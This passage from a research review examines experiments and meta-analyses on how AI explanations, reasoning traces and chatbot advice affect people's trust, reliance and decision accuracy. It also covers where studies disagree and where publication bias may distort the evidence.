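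People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03). The persuasive explanations had smaller effects, which were not statistically significant. The researchers had expected the opposite order, with extreme persuasion influencing people most and reducing accuracy most. They suggest that people did not find the extreme versions, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, convincing. People also took longer to decide after reading them.

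Accuracy did not differ measurably between the four groups (p = 0.44). An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which would explain why accuracy didn't rise. A simpler possible explanation is that an experiment of this size could easily miss a small gain. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so following it 5 percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong, would have raised accuracy by only about 2 points.

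Fok and Weld's theory also predicts this result, because a paragraph about a student's study time and absences doesn't let anyone verify whether the student passed.

### Full traces, summaries and arguments on both sides

Palod and colleagues tested the formats that people see in chatbots with visible reasoning. They recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They wanted participants who could follow an argument in mathematics, physics or chemistry but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves.

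The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model whose full reasoning users can read. Each participant saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments for and against the answer.

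| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues write in their abstract that traces and one-sided arguments "increase user acceptance of LLM predictions regardless of their correctness". In the introduction, they add that these significantly increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. That claim contradicts their table, where false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer and second lowest in the group that saw the full trace.

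In a footnote, Palod and colleagues suggest that answers alone scored high because participants who saw only the answers knew too little to tell right ones from wrong ones. But participants in the other groups had the same background, so this would imply that the explanations helped.

The share of wrong answers that people accepted measures overreliance more directly. It was almost the same with the full trace as with the answer alone, and slightly lower with the summary. Calculating these rates from the paper's separate figures for precision and recall, two standard measures of classification, gives nearly the same results. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points.

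Even that rise is weak evidence, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers and chance could easily produce a difference of 10 points between two groups. The most promising result, the 7-point fall with arguments on both sides, is weak for the same reason. The results section includes no significance tests for either result.

The clearest difference is that people accepted more right answers when they saw the full trace (75% compared with 60%). A simple comparison gives about p = 0.03, but this overstates the certainty because it treats several judgements by the same person as independent. If the difference is real, the trace helped people recognise right answers without making them accept more wrong ones. Schemmer and colleagues reported a similar pattern for highlighted words in hotel reviews, also on borderline evidence.

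People judged 60.4% of answers correctly with either full traces or two-sided arguments, compared with 53.8% with answers alone. Which of the two is better would depend on how often the AI is right. If it were right 80% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, they would judge about 69% of answers correctly with the trace and 65% with two-sided arguments. Two-sided arguments would do better if the AI were wrong more often than right.

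Srinivasan and Thomason's results with counter-arguments give some support to showing more than one side, as do Cohen and colleagues' results with LSAT explanations that covered every option. But the usefulness of a counter-argument depends on its content. In an example from Palod and colleagues, the case against a correct solution to a calculus problem lists possible mistakes, such as getting a sign wrong, that could be raised about almost any solution, and it doesn't identify an actual one.

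Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, the highest rate for any type of explanation, and for 56.5% of the full traces. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards from only the question and the answer, so it had no information about how R1 had reached that answer. The traces may not faithfully describe R1's reasoning either, but they came from the model that gave the answer.

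### Wrong answers without explanations

A chatbot can mislead people without explaining its answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 78% of the wrong answers that came with neither an explanation nor sources, so adding an explanation could raise that figure only a little. Experiments that compare explained answers with unexplained ones don't measure the influence of the answer itself.

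Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured the influence of AI advice in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that a language model was likely to get wrong, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always did. They told the model to answer briefly and did not vary explanations.

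In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% among those who could consult it. In the second, which used pre-recorded answers, the rate fell from 44% to 3%. The result was much the same in the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries do in some search engines.

People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right. In the three experiments that measured accuracy, when no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly on their own and 9.2% with the AI. Some must have given up correct answers they would have reached on their own. One of these experiments also measured confidence, which averaged 75.9 out of 100 for people with the AI and 29.6 for people without it.

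Having money at stake helped a little. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for saying "I don't know". They consulted the AI less often when using it was optional, and in all three experiments they gave more right answers than people who had the AI but no money at stake. In the last experiment, paid participants with the AI got 14% of the questions right and declined to answer 7%, so they got about 79% wrong. At those rates, they would lose 39 cents over six questions, whereas people working alone would lose about 4 cents.

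Marcoccia and colleagues write that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But following it could be sensible by Fok and Weld's standard for someone who has found chatbots reliable about films. Marcoccia and colleagues also leave open whether people would be as reluctant to say "I don't know" if the AI were usually right and answering were more often the better choice. The experiments are still good evidence that people can become much more confident and much less accurate without reading a persuasive explanation.

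The researchers did not measure trust. They suggest that people may have trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to an answer when one was in front of them, or stopped doubting sooner because the text was fluent. Only the first is misplaced trust in Lee and See's sense.

### How often people question a chatbot

Participants in these experiments knew that someone was studying their answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines ordinary use instead. It analyses 489,283 chatbot responses, each with the user's next message, from two collections of real conversations. In about three-quarters of these exchanges, the chatbot made a claim or recommendation that could be checked and the user engaged with it.

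In 28.7% of those exchanges, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on without visibly questioning it. This figure doesn't measure how often people check facts. It includes people who only offered a correction, and it leaves out anyone who opened a link, searched elsewhere or asked a friend, since the records contain only the conversation. Users who left without replying aren't counted either.

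The conversations may not be typical of all users, because one collection comes from people who chose to share theirs publicly and the other from people who agreed to be recorded. A language model sorted the replies. One person reviewed a sample of those it had marked as questioning the answer and agreed with about nine in ten, but nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed.

Questioning was concentrated in some conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five of these exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the responses. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than help with writing. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' view that people check when it is worth the effort, since a faulty command soon fails and a dull paragraph may not matter. However, the records can't show why people questioned the responses.

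Visible reasoning was not consistently linked to the kind of question people asked. In one collection, the ratio of disputes to requests for evidence was higher when the record included a reasoning trace, and in the other it was lower.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, real links reduced agreement with wrong answers, but few of the recorded responses contained a link. Software that searched for phrases about research, reports or experts found them in 31.9% of the responses, while only 1.3% contained a web address. A small manual check suggests that about a third of the phrase matches were false. Even so, responses that appealed to an outside authority would outnumber those with an address by about 16 to 1. Some links may have appeared on users' screens without being saved in the records, and newer chatbots may provide more of them, since the latest conversations date from October 2025.

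## What pooled results show and why studies disagree

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Researchers have done separate meta-analyses of trust and performance. People who find a system more explainable tend to trust it slightly more, but adding an explanation to an AI's answer hardly improves their decisions.

### Explainability and trust

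Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Squaring that figure shows that about 4% of the variation in trust is associated with explainability. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in the abstract but weak in the results section. Weak is the better word, because their own scale uses it for correlations between 0.1 and 0.3.

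The narrow interval is for the average correlation, so a new study's result could fall outside it. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance. Based on their figures, the true correlation in most settings would be between about 0 and 0.38.

They do not test what causes these differences. They count types of study, such as 30 that used methods like LIME and 25 that used models simple enough to read directly, but never compare the correlations in the two groups. They also list 30 studies as measuring trust through interviews, observation and similar methods, without explaining how these methods produced a correlation.

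Atf and Lewis conclude that explainability "does indeed bolster trust". That conclusion follows only if the studies assigned explanations at random, as Cramer and colleagues did with their art recommender. In a survey, people rate both how explainable a system is and how much they trust it, and those who already trust it may rate it as more explainable. Atf and Lewis don't say how many of the 90 studies were experiments. They required studies to report statistics such as correlation coefficients and questionnaire reliability, which surveys report more often than experiments do.

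A third factor could also produce the correlation. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), which reports an experiment described below, found that people's general readiness to trust technology predicted both how well they felt they understood an AI and how much they trusted it. If this readiness had a correlation of 0.45 with each rating, the two ratings would correlate at 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20, even if explanations had no effect on trust.

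### Explanations and performance

Meta-analyses of performance usually report differences in units of standard deviations. If the standard deviation of people's scores is 10 percentage points, a difference of 0.1 is one percentage point.

Two of these analyses are specifically about explanations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine articles, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27. Both included only experiments in which people chose between set answers and different groups received different kinds of help.

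The other two cover AI help in general, with or without explanations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. The same team then built a system of AI agents that finds and pools new experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results for 420 papers on generative AI.

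| Analysis | What it compared | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | Explained AI with no AI | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Haag, 2026 | Explained AI with no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | Explained AI with unexplained AI | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Haag, 2026 | Explained AI with unexplained AI | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Person and AI with person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
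| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Person and AI with person alone | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Person and AI with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Person and AI with the better of the two | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The 0.59 and the 0.52 combine the benefit of the explanation with the benefit of the AI's answer, so they don't show that explanations themselves help. Only a comparison with unexplained AI separates the two benefits. In that comparison, explanations add less than one percentage point if scores have a standard deviation of 10.

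Even that gain may be an overestimate. Haag graded each study for weaknesses such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The studies with a low risk of bias showed a gain of 0.05, which could be due to chance, while the few with a high risk showed 0.28. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

The kind of explanation made no clear difference either. Showing which features had influenced the AI gave a gain of 0.11, showing similar cases gave 0.07, and showing how a case would have to change to get a different answer gave −0.02. Chance could easily produce differences of that size.

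Schemmer and colleagues also found that AI with explanations helped people much more with text (0.72) than with tables of data (0.01). But both figures are relative to people who had no AI, so the difference may only mean that AI answers are more useful for text. The researchers had to leave Bansal's experiments out of their comparison between AI with and without explanations because they counted the confidence figures shown in those experiments as explanations.

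Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found no significant difference between experiments with and without explanations. This is a weaker test than Haag's because the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. But the 2026 analysis found larger gains over people working alone in experiments where generative AI explained its answers than in those where it did not (p = 0.002).

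That might mean newer models give more useful explanations, as GPT-5 seemed to do on LSAT questions. But Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. A larger gain over people working alone could also come from people following a good AI more often. The AI agents may also have made mistakes that went unnoticed, since the team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

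### When trust scores and behaviour diverge

The pooled trust scores can't predict the pooled performance figures, partly because people's behaviour can change while their questionnaire answers stay much the same. In a study that measured both, He and colleagues asked 306 people to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

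One group saw only the AI's advice. Another also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including the facts that had counted most and the smallest change that would reverse its decision. Three more groups each got the same explanations from a different chatbot. Two of the chatbots were scripted, and one of these steered people towards the facts they had considered important. The third used GPT-4 and let people type their own questions.

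| | Advice only | Dashboard | Basic scripted chatbot | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Wrong first answers corrected after right advice | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Right first answers kept against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |

The remaining chatbot gave similar results. People who saw any of the explanations followed the AI more and were much worse at resisting its mistakes. Yet their ratings of trust and reliability did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the advice, so the trust questions alone would have missed the effect. They did rate the system as more understandable and predictable, though this increase was not clear for the GPT-4 chatbot.

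The accuracy scores alone would have led to the same conclusion, since they did not differ significantly either (p = 0.059). People accepted more of the AI's mistakes, but following it more often made up for this because the AI was usually right.

People with the GPT-4 chatbot spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for those who saw only the advice, so they did not accept bad advice for lack of time. They were also worse than the other groups given explanations at naming the facts that most influenced the AI's advice. The researchers suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. They added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan for the study, so its results need repeating more than the others do.

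In this experiment, people who reported more trust tended to rely on the AI more. But a trust questionnaire can identify the more trusting people in a group and still miss a change that affects nearly everyone. People rate the system as a whole after the work is done, whereas they decide whether to follow advice with a particular explanation in front of them.

The mismatch can also go the other way. Schemmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged the fat content of meals from photographs. People spotted the AI's mistakes more easily when its explanations showed similar meals, but they preferred and trusted explanations that stated a rule. A company that chose explanations by asking users which they trusted would have picked the kind that was less useful for spotting mistakes.

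Even studies that measure behaviour disagree. Of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that interventions such as explanations improved appropriate reliance, five found that they worsened it, and six found no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices.

### How the design changes the result

Some of the disagreement comes from the tasks. Two experiments by Alufaisan and colleagues, which Schemmer and colleagues include, used the same kind of explanation, a short rule listing the facts that were enough to determine the AI's prediction. When people predicted incomes, those with explanations got 73% right and those without got 70%. When people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, those with explanations got 60% right and those without got 63.9%. The format of the explanation can't account for this contrast, but chance may account for part of it,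 because each group had 50 people.

Results also depend on how accurate the AI is relative to people. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own score. When classifying photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Across all 106 experiments, people working with the AI outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were more accurate than the AI, and did worse than the better one by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate.

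Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore the AI. An explanation might therefore help birdwatchers but mislead people guessing whether hotel reviews are fake. Haag could not test this because the studies either left out details such as the AI's accuracy or were too similar to compare.

The mix of cases can reverse a result. In Carton and colleagues' experiment on toxic comments, highlighting tended to make people miss more toxic comments but wrongly flag fewer harmless ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The same behaviour would have looked like a benefit if most of the comments had been harmless, and like a harm if most had been toxic. Similarly, when explanations make people accept more advice of every kind, the result depends on how much of the advice is wrong.

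Whether people can check the answer may matter more than any of this. Fok and Weld's list of past experiments suggests so, but none of the meta-analyses compares tasks where people could check the answer with tasks where they couldn't. An average of 0.09 could therefore combine a real benefit in a few checkable tasks with no benefit, or some harm, in the rest. This would fit Haag's finding that removing the five most unusual results hardly changed the average but cut the share of variation due to real differences from 50% to 15%.

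### Missing studies

Journals may be more willing to publish positive results than null ones, and researchers may not write up experiments that found no effect. This publication bias affects small studies most, because they reach statistical significance only if the effect looks large. If the small studies in a meta-analysis report larger effects than the big ones, some small studies that found little or no effect may be missing.

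In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern when comparing people using AI with people working alone, but not when comparing them with the better of the person and the AI. The 2026 analysis found the same. So AI help may improve people's work less than the published averages suggest. But the pattern could also arise with no studies missing. For example, online workers benefited less from generative AI than other participants did, which would produce the pattern if experiments with online workers also tend to be larger.

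Haag found no sign of publication bias in the comparison that isolates the effect of explanations. This makes sense, since the finding that explanations don't help has been publishable for years. Poor study quality is the better-documented problem there.

The trust estimate is more vulnerable to bias from missing studies. Atf and Lewis checked for publication bias by looking at a plot of the results, without running a statistical test. They also searched only for papers with both "explainability" and "trust" in the title, abstract or keywords. A researcher who included a trust questionnaire and found no effect might leave trust out of the abstract, and the search would then miss the paper.

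### Boiled eggs and a pancake robot

Two recent experiments seem to contradict each other about whether explanations raise trust. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) report in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* that explanations raised trust in every format they tried, while Winikoff (2026) reports in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* that full explanations reduced it.

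Chakraborty and colleagues had 213 people adjust the settings of a simulated machine to soft-boil eggs. An AI recommended settings that were slightly off, and people had five tries at each egg, learning after each try whether it was undercooked or overcooked. They cooked three eggs without explanations, then three with explanations in the form of a bar chart, a list of rules or text. The share of perfect eggs rose from 29% to 54%. Average trust rose from 58.6 to 61.2 on Körber's questionnaire, which is scored from 19 to 95.

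The explanations said which settings to change and usually gave a range to try. For an ostrich egg, the AI recommended a yolk temperature of 63 degrees, the written explanation gave a range of 61 to 62, and the right answer was 62. The explanation was closer to a better recommendation than to a reason for the original one. People could also check the advice immediately by cooking the egg.

The rise in trust is harder to credit to the explanations, because everyone used the system without them first. By the time people saw explanations, they had had more practice and more success, and either could have made them like the system better. Judging by the rounded averages, nearly half of the rise came from questions about familiarity with such systems and general readiness to trust, which an explanation should hardly affect. Scores on the questions directly about trust rose from 3.1 to 3.4 out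 of 5, but practice or success could also explain that rise.

Winikoff tested programs that choose actions by combining goals with beliefs about the world. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations. Some saw no explanation, some a full one, and some a contrastive one, which explains only why the system did one thing instead of another.

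Full explanations can be tedious. In one of Winikoff's examples, a program fetches its own staff card on the way to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague was not in her office. If someone asks why the program didn't borrow a colleague's card, the contrastive explanation has only two parts: its own card was available, and it preferred to use it.

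Among the 104 people in the analysis, median trust in both systems was slightly lower with full explanations than with none. The difference was not statistically significant, so the data do not support the claim that full explanations reduced trust. Two other results are firmer. People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, by half a point out of 5. In two of the six situations, people who saw full explanations were less sure that the system had done the right thing than people who saw none.

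The two experiments therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. One found a small rise in trust that could be partly due to practice, and the other found a fall that could be due to chance. The explanations also served different purposes. Someone with an undercooked egg needs to know what to change, but someone reading about a robot that has just flipped a pancake may see nothing to explain, and a long list of reasons could make a sensible action seem doubtful.

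Participants in Winikoff's experiment never had to act on what the systems did, so their answers can't show whether they would have relied on those systems. Neither experiment included a system that deserved distrust, so neither could test whether explanations would have helped people recognise one.
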